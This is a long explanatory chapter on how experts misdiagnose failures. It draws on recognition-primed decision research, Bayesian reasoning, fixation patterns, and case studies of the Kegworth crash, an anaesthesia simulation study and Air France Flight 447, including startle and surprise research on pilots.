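Misleading instruments account for only part of a misdiagnosis. On the Merlin and at Three Mile Island, people reached an explanation before they had much evidence, and it then affected how they understood everything else they saw. Experts in many fields diagnose by recognising a familiar situation, and this usually works well, so these people weren't being careless.

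### How experts recognise a situation

In the mid-1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein began interviewing experienced fire commanders about their decisions at fires. He expected them to have compared at least two courses of action, but most of the time they had recognized what kind of fire it was, thought of one thing to do and done it. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision.

In Klein's model, a commander matches a few cues at the scene to a familiar type of situation. Recognising the type brings to mind which cues matter, what will probably happen next, and what usually works. If the usual response seems doubtful, the commander imagines carrying it out and looks for problems. If the commander finds none, he or she acts. Otherwise the commander adjusts the plan or moves on to the next idea, and stops at the first that seems workable.

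People can diagnose in the same way, holding one explanation at a time and looking for another only when the first fails this mental test. In *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008) contrast this with an ideal reasoner who keeps every possible explanation in mind and revises the probability of each whenever new information arrives. They consider this ideal beyond human capacity, even for well-structured problems.

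Klein's model has a safeguard, because experts who recognize a situation also expect certain things to follow, and can notice when they don't. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant who led his crew into a house to put out what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. Water had less effect than he expected, the living room was too hot for a fire of that size, and the fire was oddly quiet. He could not explain why it wasn't behaving like a kitchen fire, but he ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about.

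This safeguard depends on experience. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Klein to find out where they disagreed. Both concluded that intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular and the person has had long practice in it with clear feedback, and that confidence is a poor guide to whether those conditions hold. An operator has had no such practice with an unfamiliar failure, but may still feel that they recognise it.

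Klein's model has spread beyond firefighting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016), a literature review, includes it in a chapter on decisions in nuclear plants. The model fits control rooms imperfectly because crews there work as a team and from written procedures, which fire commanders mostly do not.

### Betting on the familiar fault

Klein's model does not specify which explanation comes to mind when the cues fit more than one. In *Human Error*, Reason proposed an answer based on two processes by which memory fills gaps in incomplete evidence. In similarity matching, the cues bring to mind the known situations that resemble them most. Early signs of trouble are often vague, so several situations may match about equally well. In frequency gambling, the person then settles on the one they have met most often, usually without noticing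 that this is a bet on the odds.

On the Merlin, similarity could not separate the two possible faults, but the crew had met one of them far more often in training.

Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, describe a medical case that looks similar. An elderly patient with diabetes and worsening heart failure needed an urgent operation to remove a blood clot from an arm. Patients with signs of heart failure often have too much fluid in their blood vessels, and the anaesthetist apparently assumed that this one did. But the patient had very high blood sugar and had received a diuretic, both of which cause the body to lose water. When the anaesthetist gave a drug to lower the patient's blood pressure, the upper figure fell from about 200 to 90 within ten minutes, much further than intended. Colleagues who reviewed the case thought the patient had probably needed more fluid.

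The patient survived but had a heart attack around the time of the operation. The attack may have begun before the anaesthetist was involved, so the misjudgement may not have caused it. Cook and Woods also point out that many of the anaesthetist's actions were appropriate, and that the doctors who had seen the patient earlier had missed the same thing.

In Reason's account, people tend to think first of the faults they have met most often, which may not be the faults that occur most often. Simulator sessions count as encounters, so a pilot who rehearses engine failure twice a year will have met it dozens of times by mid-career, even without a real one. The people who choose the exercises therefore influence what crews think of first in an emergency.

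One premise of *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) is that the same factors govern expertise and error. Frequency gambling, for example, usually produces a correct diagnosis within seconds but occasionally produces a wrong one, even though the operator is doing the same thing each time.

### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability from evidence, shows why it is usually sound to assume a familiar fault. Suppose that a familiar fault causes 98 per cent of one type of alarm and an unfamiliar fault causes the other 2 per cent (these figures are invented). The first symptom the operator sees appears in 30 per cent of cases of the familiar fault and 90 per cent of cases of the unfamiliar one.

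This symptom is evidence for the unfamiliar fault, because that fault is three times as likely to produce it. But out of 1,000 alarms, the familiar fault causes 980, and 294 of those come with the symptom. The unfamiliar fault causes the other 20, and 18 of those come with it. So only 18 of the 312 alarms with the symptom, or about 6 per cent, come from the unfamiliar fault. An operator who sees the symptom and assumes the familiar fault will be right about 94 per cent of the time.

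Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The operator multiplies the odds before a reading by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that reading under one fault divided by its probability under the other:

odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

Here the odds of the unfamiliar fault start at 2 to 98, and the first symptom triples them to 6 to 98. Suppose two more readings arrive, each ten times as likely under the unfamiliar fault. The odds rise to 60 to 98 and then to 600 to 98, so the unfamiliar fault is now much the more likely explanation. An operator who half dismisses each reading as a bad gauge, and treats it as only twice as likely under the unfamiliar fault, ends up at 24 to 98.

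| Evidence so far | Unfamiliar fault, readings counted in full | Unfamiliar fault, later readings half dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| First symptom | 6% | 6% |
| One contrary reading | 38% | 11% |
| Two contrary readings | 86% | 20% |

Both operators have considered the same readings, but the second has given each one less weight and would need seven such readings to be as sure as the first is after two.

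An operator can be right to discount a reading if the gauge may be broken. Suppose that a working gauge reads high 90 per cent of the time under the unfamiliar fault and 9 per cent of the time under the familiar one, a ratio of ten to one, while a broken gauge reads high 72 per cent of the time under either fault. If the gauge is as likely to be broken as not, averaging the two cases gives a high reading 81 per cent of the time under the unfamiliar fault and 40.5 per cent under the familiar one, so the ratio falls to two to one. If only one gauge in a hundred is broken, the ratio stays above nine to one, and the operator should discount the reading only slightly.

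The operator's reason for doubting the gauge therefore matters. A record of faults is a good reason, and the operators at Three Mile Island had such a record for the hot pipe they explained away. But an operator who discounts the gauge further because it conflicts with the favoured explanation is counting the same fact twice, since the starting figure of 98 per cent already reflects how common the familiar fault is.

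The example assumes that the readings are independent and that the operator has thought of the unfamiliar fault. Both assumptions often fail in practice. Two gauges on the same failed power supply may both be wrong, so the second adds little evidence. An operator who has never considered the fault in effect gives it a probability of zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise it. The operator can then explain contrary readings only by blaming the gauge. I expect this accounts for many cases that look like stubbornness.

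### Three forms of fixation

Fixation means keeping an explanation despite evidence that should have overturned it. Véronique De Keyser, a Belgian psychologist, and David Woods, an American specialist in how people work with complex systems, described three forms of it in *Fixation Errors* (1990).

In "this and nothing else", people hold on to one explanation or plan. They keep repeating the same action or checking the same instrument, and may even remark that it isn't working. In "everything but that", they go through one explanation after another but never consider the right one. To an observer this looks like the opposite of fixation, because they keep changing their minds. In "everything is fine", they don't accept that there is a serious problem, and they attribute each warning to a faulty instrument or a harmless cause.

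These labels describe behavior that an observer sees, which may have different causes. An operator who keeps checking one gauge may be too sure of an explanation or may have no other ideas. Judging that evidence "should have" overturned an explanation also requires estimating how strong the evidence was at the time, which is harder once everyone knows the answer.

Psychologists have found that people who have settled on an explanation prefer information that supports it, a general tendency that would encourage fixation. Morrison and colleagues cite research in which this preference was stronger when the information arrived piece by piece. Operators in an emergency nearly always get information this way, so they can explain away each reading as it comes and may never look at all the contrary readings together.

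### The Kegworth crash

On the evening of 8 January 1989, British Midland Flight 92, a twin-engine Boeing 737-400, was climbing out of London Heathrow towards Belfast with 126 people on board. At 28,300 feet, part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch traced the break to metal fatigue, caused by a vibration that certification tests had failed to reveal (Trimble, 1990, *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*).

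The damaged engine began to surge, meaning the airflow through it repeatedly broke down and recovered. The aircraft shuddered, and a burning smell came through the air conditioning because the blade tips were rubbing against their seals. No fire warning sounded. The checklist had one drill for vibration and another for smoke, but none for both together, and neither pilot had experienced the combination before.

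The commander took over the controls from the first officer, disconnected the autopilot and asked which engine was causing the trouble. The first officer began to say "left", then said it was the right one. The commander told him to throttle it back. About 20 seconds after the shuddering began, the crew disconnected the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, and closed the throttle of the right-hand engine, which was working normally.

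#### Why the crew chose the right-hand engine

Nobody knows why the first officer settled on the right-hand engine, and he could not remember afterwards what he had seen on the instruments. Trimble suggests that he may have found the readings hard to interpret or looked during a six-second lull between surges. He had also been flying the aircraft until a few seconds earlier, so he had probably been paying less attention to the engine instruments than a monitoring pilot would have.

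The commander's stated reason was that he thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, which he believed got most of its air from the right-hand engine. This might have been fair reasoning on other aircraft he had flown, but on the 737-400 the left engine also supplies some of the cabin's air. Retellings of the accident often repeat this explanation, but Trimble doubts it had much influence in the few seconds available. The pilots had noticed the fumes in the cockpit, and the commander did not learn until later that there had been smoke in the cabin too. Trimble thinks the commander more likely accepted the first officer's answer, believing it came from a clear reading on the instruments.

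Both pilots were new to the 737-400. The commander had over 13,000 flying hours but only 23 on this version of the 737, and the first officer had 53 on it. The aircraft's engine display used small lights instead of full-length mechanical pointers, and the airline had no simulator with this display. Pilots were therefore likely to first see abnormal readings on it in flight, while an engine was failing.

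#### Why the symptoms eased

The shuddering stopped within a second or two of the right-hand throttle closing. Trimble attributes this to the autothrottle. After the blade broke, the left engine could no longer sustain the power needed for the climb. It kept surging while the autothrottle moved the left throttle back and forth in response to the changes in fan speed. The autothrottle had just set the left throttle slightly lower when the crew disconnected it, and the engine recovered at that setting.

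The crew probably stopped the shuddering by disconnecting the autothrottle, not by throttling back the right-hand engine. They did both at almost the same time and had no way of telling which had worked.

By Bayes' rule, the Kegworth pilots were right to become more confident in their explanation when the shaking stopped. Throttling back an engine that is shaking an aircraft should stop the shaking, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stopped just then for another reason. Trimble concludes that only an exceptional crew would have questioned the connection. The most striking evidence the pilots received after their decision supported the wrong explanation, although Kegworth is often told as a story of pilots who ignored the evidence.

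The first decision was also less harmful than it looks. A pilot who cannot tell from the instruments which engine is vibrating should throttle back each in turn and see what happens. Trimble thinks the accident would probably not have occurred if the left engine had kept surging, because the crew would have seen that they had throttled back the wrong one.

#### The contrary evidence

The pilots still had some contrary evidence in front of them. The left engine's vibration indicator had gone to the top of its scale within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes, and the engine's fuel flow was erratic. Neither pilot noticed these signs. The indicator's pointer was small and close to a brighter display of the same colour, and nothing flashed or sounded to alert them.

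The commander also had some reason to disregard the vibration gauge. Vibration gauges were unreliable on older jets such as the DC-9, which he had flown, and many pilots had sensibly learned to give them little weight. The one on the 737-400 was much better, but his training had not drawn his attention to the improvement.

Forty-three seconds after the shuddering began, the commander ordered the first officer to shut down the right-hand engine, then waited to see what happened. Radio calls delayed them further, and they shut it down at two minutes and seven seconds. Trimble found no sign on the voice recorder that they had checked the engine instruments again before doing so. They could also no longer make a useful comparison of the two engines' readings at the same power, because the right-hand engine had been at idle since they closed its throttle. The smell and smoke cleared from the cockpit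 after the shutdown, and the commander said later that this finally convinced him the right-hand engine had been the faulty one.

From then on, the crew fit the "everything is fine" pattern that De Keyser and Woods describe. The pilots believed they had dealt with the emergency and only had to land on one engine.

Many passengers and three cabin attendants at the back had seen flames or sparks from the left engine. When the commander announced that he had shut down the right-hand engine, some passengers were puzzled, but nobody told the crew. Trimble suggests that they assumed the pilots knew better or had misspoken. The attendants said they had not heard which engine he named. The commander had asked the senior attendant whether there had been smoke in the cabin, and the attendant said there had. This fitted the commander's theory about the air conditioning, but damage to either engine could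 have put smoke in the cabin. If he had asked a more open question, such as what people in the cabin had seen, he might have learned about the flames.

#### The interrupted review

At 20:12:28, nearly seven and a half minutes after the blade broke, the commander began to review what had happened. He asked what indications they had actually had, and mentioned rapid vibration and smoke. Then air traffic control called with a new heading, clearance to descend further and an instruction to change radio frequency, and he never returned to his review. After the frequency change, the first officer started the checklist for an approach with one engine, but the airport controller interrupted by asking the commander to make a test call to the fire service, which did not answer. The first officer had also spent two minutes trying unsuccessfully to programme the flight computer for the new destination.

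Trimble thinks that with more time the commander might have realised that the crew could have shut down the wrong engine. This is possible but far from certain. The left engine was now at low power, its vibration reading had dropped to only a little above normal, and no other instrument showed the damage. The commander would have had to work mainly from memory, and neither pilot remembered a reading that pointed to the left engine. He also did little to make time for a review, since he flew by hand when he could have re-engaged the autopilot and did not ask for a quieter radio frequency.

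About four and a half minutes before the crash, he increased power on the left engine. It responded, which must have reassured him. Its vibration indicator went back to the top of its scale, but again neither pilot noticed. At 900 feet, 2.4 nautical miles from the runway at East Midlands Airport, the engine lost nearly all its power. The crew tried to restart the right engine but had less than a minute. The aircraft hit the ground beside the M1 motorway near Kegworth, and 47 people died.

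The crew had chosen the wrong engine within about 20 seconds, but almost 20 minutes passed between the first shudder and the crash. Haste explains how they reached the wrong diagnosis, but the false confirmation and the busy descent seem more important in explaining why they kept it.

### Thirty-nine doctors and a blocked tube

Kegworth involved one crew and an unusual coincidence, but Jenny Rudolph, who studies learning and simulation in medicine, watched many people tackle the same problem. Morrison and colleagues describe her study, in which 39 advanced anaesthesia trainees each took over a case in a realistic simulated operating theatre, with staff, equipment and a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient.

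The patient was a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. Soon after the doctor took over, her blood oxygen began to fall because the ventilator was not moving enough air into her lungs. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could each have explained this, but there was evidence against each. The actual cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube. Some air still got through, but not enough to keep her alive, and treatments for other conditions brought no lasting improvement.

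Rudolph recorded what the doctors said about their diagnoses, tests and treatments as they worked, and reviewed the video with them afterwards. She sorted the doctors into four patterns. The figures in the last three columns are averages.

| Pattern | Doctors | Doctors who solved the breathing problem | Different diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite diagnosis | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis |
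|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The stalled doctors produced hardly any diagnoses and did very little. The fixated doctors soon found a plausible but wrong diagnosis and kept coming back to it, often repeating the same treatment step. They considered other possibilities, nearly four on average, but did not pursue them far enough to change their minds.

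The largest group of doctors moved from one reasonable diagnosis to another without carrying out enough steps to rule any of them out. This is called "vagabonding", a term from the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who had seen similar behaviour in people dealing with public policy. None of the doctors in this group solved the problem, although they considered more diagnoses than the adaptive doctors did.

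This is a problem for the usual advice about fixation, which is to consider more alternatives. The adaptive doctors also considered several diagnoses, but they completed more of the standard steps for each one and so learned whether to keep it. For example, a doctor who thinks the breathing tube may be blocked can check by passing a suction catheter down it, instead of moving on to another diagnosis without finding out.

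Nine doctors diagnosed the blockage, but only seven solved the breathing problem. Rudolph defined the patterns partly by how many diagnoses the doctors considered and how many steps they took, so the groups would be expected to differ on those measures. The finding that only adaptive doctors succeeded is more informative, though it comes from one scenario and a small group. The participants were trainees who had learned about blocked tubes, even if this one did not show the textbook signs. A truly unfamiliar failure would presumably have been harder.

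The doctors' behaviour also only partly fits Klein's model. More than half of them compared diagnoses side by side, whereas in his model people consider one at a time. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the model suits highly expert people for whom testing a theory is difficult or dangerous, such as a commander who can do so only by entering a building that may collapse. Doctors learn to keep several diagnoses in mind and run tests that distinguish between them.

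### A feedback model of diagnosis

Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009) built a theory of diagnosis on this study in *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* and explored the theory with a computer model. The 2008 paper describes the model in detail. The model has three processes, which run at the same time and affect each other.

The first is acting, in which the simulated doctor works through the tests and treatments for the current leading diagnosis. Each completed step provides new cues. As a simplification, the cues in the model support a correct diagnosis and count against a wrong one.

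Interpreting means using those cues to revise how plausible the leading diagnosis seems. As the diagnosis comes to seem more plausible, the doctor gives less weight to new cues, which lets it seem more plausible still. Morrison and colleagues call this the self-fulfilling interpretation loop. It resembles the half-dismissed gauges in the Bayes example, except that the doctor discounts new cues more heavily as confidence in the diagnosis grows.

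Meanwhile, the doctor develops an alternative diagnosis. It becomes more plausible the longer the patient's problem continues, but more slowly when the doctor is confident in the leading diagnosis. If the alternative becomes more plausible than the leading diagnosis, the doctor switches to it and starts again with the first step for the new diagnosis.

Morrison and colleagues ran the model with a series of diagnoses in which only the fourth was right. They varied one setting, which controlled how sharply confidence reduced the weight given to new cues. When the effect was strong, the simulated doctor settled on the first diagnosis and never left it. When it was moderate, the doctor gave up three wrong diagnoses in turn, reached the fourth and kept it. When it was weak, the doctor dropped the wrong diagnoses faster but also dropped the right one, because another diagnosis overtook it before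 the tests had produced enough support, and then went on switching indefinitely.

The last result explains why some bias towards the current explanation can help. Even a correct new diagnosis starts with little evidence, and someone has to stay with it long enough to collect more. In this model, a doctor with too little confirmation bias never finishes a test, although psychologists usually treat that bias as a defect. Vagabonding also differs from "everything but that" because a vagabonding doctor may think of the right answer and then drop it.

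The speed of action also matters. Morrison and colleagues started from the settings that produced vagabonding and varied the time the simulated doctor needed to take steps, from one minute to sixteen. The eleven runs fell into two groups. When the doctor acted quickly, evidence for the right diagnosis arrived in time and the doctor kept that diagnosis, but in the slower runs the evidence came too late. Near the boundary between the groups, a small difference in speed determined whether the doctor kept the right diagnosis.

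The model shows that these three processes are enough to produce the patterns, but not that they did so in the 39 doctors. Its builders adjusted the settings until the output resembled what Rudolph had seen, so the resemblance is not an independent test. A better test would be to measure how much weight people give to contrary cues and then predict who will become fixated on a new problem.

The assumption that tests always give truthful cues is a more serious restriction. It is reasonable for a blocked breathing tube, where the wrong treatment does not help for long. At Kegworth, the pilots acted on a wrong diagnosis and the aircraft stopped shuddering, which seemed to confirm it. In the model, acting faster would have exposed their mistake. The only drawback of a test in the model is the time it takes, but the next step on the Merlin was to switch off two engines. Operators who want to learn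 by acting therefore need a step they can reverse. At Kegworth, closing a throttle was reversible until the crew shut the engine down.

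## What surprise and shortage of time do to diagnosis

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had far less time than the Kegworth pilots, who had almost 20 minutes to discover that they had shut down the wrong engine. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of their Airbus A330 disconnected, and within a minute they had climbed and slowed until the aircraft could no longer stay in the air, although both engines and all the flight controls were working. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

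Search teams found the flight recorders in 2011, on the seabed nearly 4,000 metres down. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, could then reconstruct almost second by second what the aircraft did and what the pilots said, but it could not reconstruct what they were thinking.

### The last minutes of Air France 447

The aircraft was on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, approaching the belt of tropical storms near the equator. The long flight needed three pilots. The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, left for a rest break at about 2:02 a.m. UTC. The 32-year-old co-pilot in the right-hand seat was flying. The captain had in effect made him relief captain but had never said so in front of both co-pilots. The monitoring pilot in the left-hand seat was 37, had more than twice the younger man's flying hours and held a post in the airline's operations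 centre.

The pilot flying was uneasy about the weather and had suggested several times that they climb out of the cloud, but the captain had not really responded. Nobody mentioned that ice crystals might block the pitot tubes that measure airspeed, although this had happened to other crews and Air France had sent its pilots information about it.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and then the autothrust, which sets engine power. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot tubes. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the computers switched the flight controls to alternate law, a backup mode without the usual protection against a stall.

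The aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying said he had the controls and moved his sidestick left and back. He overcorrected the roll, swinging the stick almost from stop to stop, and within ten seconds he had also raised the nose to 11 degrees. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. At that height, it could climb that fast only by losing speed.

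The stall warning sounded briefly, and the monitoring pilot asked what it was. Eleven seconds after the disconnection he said, "we've lost the speeds". He was right, and the pilot flying said much the same. Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and both men had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, but neither called for it. In the simulator the speed readings had simply disagreed. On this flight, one message after another appeared on the central display, and none of them showed that the computers had rejected the speed measurements. One included a maximum speed without a minimum. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

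The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. Half a minute after the disconnection, the left-hand speed display was correct again, at 223 knots. The original fault was clearing up by itself, and the aircraft had not yet stalled.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning came on again, this time for 54 seconds. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack), and the remedy is to lower the nose. The pilot flying selected full power and raised the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. Neither pilot mentioned the warning or the buffet, the shaking that accompanies a stall.

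The monitoring pilot briefly took control, but the pilot flying took it back without saying anything. When the captain returned, a little over a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. The stall warning stopped at almost the same moment. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and they could not trigger the warning without those readings. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the readings became valid again, and the warning returned. At least twice he reacted by raising the nose, which stopped the warning.

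The alarm therefore sounded when the crew took the right action and stopped when they took the wrong one. This gave them false confirmation, as at Kegworth, but it probably came too late to decide the outcome. The investigators thought that by about 2:12, shortly after the captain returned, only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered. The recording ended at 2:14:28 with the nose still 16 degrees up.

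### What the pilots may have been thinking

The recorders show what the pilots did with the controls and what they said. The pilot flying never said why he was raising the nose, so every account of his reasons is an inference, including the investigators'.

They found his first pull fairly easy to understand. The disconnection had startled him, he had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and he may have felt the aircraft drop. He may also have been trying to regain height he had not lost, because the blocked tubes had made his altimeter show a false drop of about 330 feet.

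It is harder to explain why he kept the nose up. The BEA offered several possible reasons and did not choose among them. For example, the roll may have absorbed his attention, or he may have half consciously begun the climb he had wanted to make before the emergency.

He may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. This explanation has more evidence for it than the others. He reduced power shortly before the long stall warning, and 51 seconds after it began he said he had the impression that they "have speed", pulled the power back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The pilots' teaching materials had also associated buffet with excessive speed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. However, between those two power reductions he had selected full power, which makes sense in a stall but would be dangerous in an overspeed. The investigators concluded that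 he was mixing the responses to two opposite problems.

The flight director may have encouraged him. It shows a pair of green bars on the pilot's main display, which the pilot follows to steer the aircraft. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times. Four seconds before the long stall warning, they came back in a mode that directed a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, so a pilot who followed them would have raised the nose. The recorder did not store the bars' position, so the investigators had to reconstruct it from other data. Nobody can tell whether he was looking at the bars, but the investigators thought it likely. Neither pilot called for the procedure that would have had them switch the flight director off.

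Both pilots may have distrusted the stall warning. Many pilots believed that this type of aircraft could not stall, which was true only while the normal protections were working. In earlier cases of lost airspeed, almost all the crews who heard the warning had found it surprising and irrelevant.

This crew correctly identified the loss of airspeed within seconds, but failed to connect it with anything else that was happening. The monitoring pilot told the captain that they had tried everything and did not understand. Fixation on one wrong explanation, as at Kegworth, therefore does not describe them very well. Only the idea of excessive speed resembles a misdiagnosis, and the pilot flying did not voice it until after the aircraft had stalled.

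The earlier incidents also show that the situation required little diagnosis. None of the crews had used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, but their aircraft had stayed close to their intended paths. In alternate law, an A330 practically holds level flight unless the pilot moves the stick forward or back. The crew of Flight 447 could have spent a full minute without understanding the fault, and been in little danger, if they had left the nose roughly where it was. They ran short of time mainly because of the climb.

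### The verdict of May 2026

In 2023 a lower French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter because, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, it found that both had made mistakes but that nobody had proved the mistakes caused the crash. The Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies on 21 May 2026, after an eight-week trial between September and December 2025, and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

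Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports the accusations that Air France had not trained its pilots for pitot tube icing despite knowing the risk, and that Airbus had not done enough to warn airlines or make sure that crews were trained. Prosecutors had to prove that the companies were negligent and that the negligence caused the crash, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026). The case failed on causation in 2023, when the prosecutors themselves had asked for the charges to be dropped, though they later appealed. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted.

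The court went further than the BEA, whose job is not to assign blame, and held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The BEA listed the pilots' inputs among the events that led to the crash, alongside gaps in training, the confusing displays and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. Both accounts allow that the pilot flying stalled the aircraft and that others had left him badly prepared, but they differ over whether his part reduces anyone else's responsibility. Both companies said they would appeal, so the verdict may not be final.

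### Three effects with different durations

Startle and surprise are different effects, though pilots often use the words interchangeably. Both are easy to confuse with a third, the loss of awareness and skill that comes from leaving the work to automation. All three may have affected the crew of Flight 447, but they have different causes and wear off at different rates.

Startle is the body's reaction to something sudden and intense. The reflex itself, a blink and a flinch, comes within about a tenth of a second, according to *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026). If the threat seems to continue, a stress response follows, with a faster heartbeat and a rise in the hormone cortisol. A strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds, according to an article from the Flight Safety Foundation.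 Richard Thackray, a psychologist who reviewed laboratory studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1988, found that people processed information less well for 17 to 60 seconds. The figures vary because the studies used different shocks and tasks, but none exceeds a minute. Startle could therefore account for most of the climb on Flight 447, but not, by itself, for the next three minutes.

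Surprise is a mismatch between what someone expects and what they perceive. It can occur without startle, as when a reading drifts slowly to a value that makes no sense. Startle can also occur without surprise, as in Inside Science's example of a pilot who flinches at lightning they fully expected. An autopilot that suddenly shuts off can both surprise and startle a pilot. Surprise lasts until the person finds an explanation that fits, which the crew of Flight 447 apparently never did.

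Surprise also seems to be much more common than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites a count of 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle among voluntary reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System from 1994 to 2013. The counts depend on which words pilots choose, so they are a rough guide at best. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that most surprises in a cockpit have no consequences.

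The third effect, the out-of-the-loop problem, has two parts. A person monitoring automation may lose track of the system's current state within minutes, and needs time to catch up after taking over. In a driving simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers who took back control from an automated car needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Operators also lose skill over months or years, as Bainbridge described, and cannot regain it during an emergency.

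The pilot flying on Flight 447 had been worrying about the weather for half an hour, so his difficulty was more a lack of skill than of attention. Neither co-pilot had ever trained in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, where it responds differently and the margin before a stall is small. In normal service, the autopilot did that work.

### Frames and reframing

Annemarie Landman, of Delft University of Technology and the research organisation TNO, and her colleagues built a conceptual model of how startle and surprise affect pilots. The model uses the idea of a frame, which is learned knowledge of what to expect and what to do in a type of situation. A frame is similar to a mental model, but a person has many frames and uses one at a time.

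In the model, a pilot interprets incoming information through the active frame. As long as the information fits, the pilot hardly has to think. When something does not fit, the pilot is surprised and has to adjust the frame or replace it. Landman and her colleagues call this reframing, and it takes effort. It corresponds roughly to the move from Rasmussen's rule-based level to his knowledge-based level. Until the pilot has reframed, they may be unable to recall the right procedure even if they know it well, because it is stored with a frame that is not active.

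In the model, startle acts through stress, which draws attention to whatever is loud, bright or threatening and leaves less capacity for deliberate thought. Surprise requires a pilot to reframe the situation, which takes deliberate thought, so stress makes reframing harder. A pilot who cannot reframe may stay confused, lose their grip on the situation or adopt another wrong frame. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* describes a further danger in the model, that a stressed pilot will focus on confirming the wrong frame instead of looking for other information.

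The model fits Flight 447 well. The pilot flying expected turbulence, and he first acted as if he were fighting it. The procedure he needed belonged to a frame he had learned in a quiet simulator session at low altitude, with different symptoms. But the good fit is weak evidence, because Landman and her colleagues developed the model with the accident in mind, and a model that allows for confusion, loss of grip on the situation or a wrong new frame can fit almost any bad outcome. Its prediction about ordinary pilots is easier to test. They should find the same emergency harder to handle when it does not match their active frame, even if they have just practised the response.

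### Testing pilots with unexpected emergencies

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, worked with two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, on an early test of this idea. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release, covers their 2013 study and the question of whether crashes in which pilots failed to apply their training were rare exceptions. The researchers put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and gave them three emergencies that airlines must practise regularly: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency both as it was usually practised in training and in a less predictable form.

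In the familiar version, the pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways. In the unexpected version, their responses were slower and less appropriate, and they varied widely. Casner and his colleagues concluded that pilots had practised how to respond but had hardly practised recognising the situation, because in training they always knew what was coming. Landman and colleagues pointed out that the study did not check how surprised the pilots were. It therefore cannot show whether surprise or some other difference between the two versions made the task harder.

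Landman and colleagues designed their 2017 experiment to close this gap. They tested 20 airline pilots, who had flown nearly 7,000 hours on average, in a motion simulator that could reproduce how an airliner behaves beyond the point of stall. After a briefing on the FAA's recovery procedure, each pilot practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, four of them stalls. They repeated the last one until they could do it well, which took two or three attempts on average.

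Each pilot then flew the same stall twice. A strong tailwind took 75 knots off the airspeed in five seconds while the simulator adjusted the trim to push the nose up without the pilot's knowledge. In one version, the experimenters told the pilot the stall would come at a particular landmark. In the other, they claimed that stall practice was over and that the pilot would now be judging illusions of movement. Just before this stall, they asked the pilot for a rating on a sickness scale mounted low beside the throttles. Half the pilots flew the surprise version first.

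The researchers scored four steps of the procedure from the simulator's data:

- switching off the autothrottle at least two seconds before making any large control movement;
- lowering the nose before making strong corrections to roll;
- keeping the nose down for long enough that the stall warning did not return;
- using the pitch trim to help.

The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the procedure when the stall surprised them. Questionnaires and physiological measurements confirmed that the deception had mainly increased surprise and, to a lesser extent, startle.

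The pilots had practised the recovery only minutes earlier, so neither ignorance nor faded skill can explain the difference. A pilot who last practised stalls years ago would probably do worse than they did. The sickness scale complicates the result, because a pilot looking away from the instruments will notice a stall later whether or not it is surprising. Landman and colleagues intended this distraction as part of the surprise, but they therefore measured the two effects together. They also judged pilots by whether they followed the procedure, and a pilot can break one of its rules and still recover safely.

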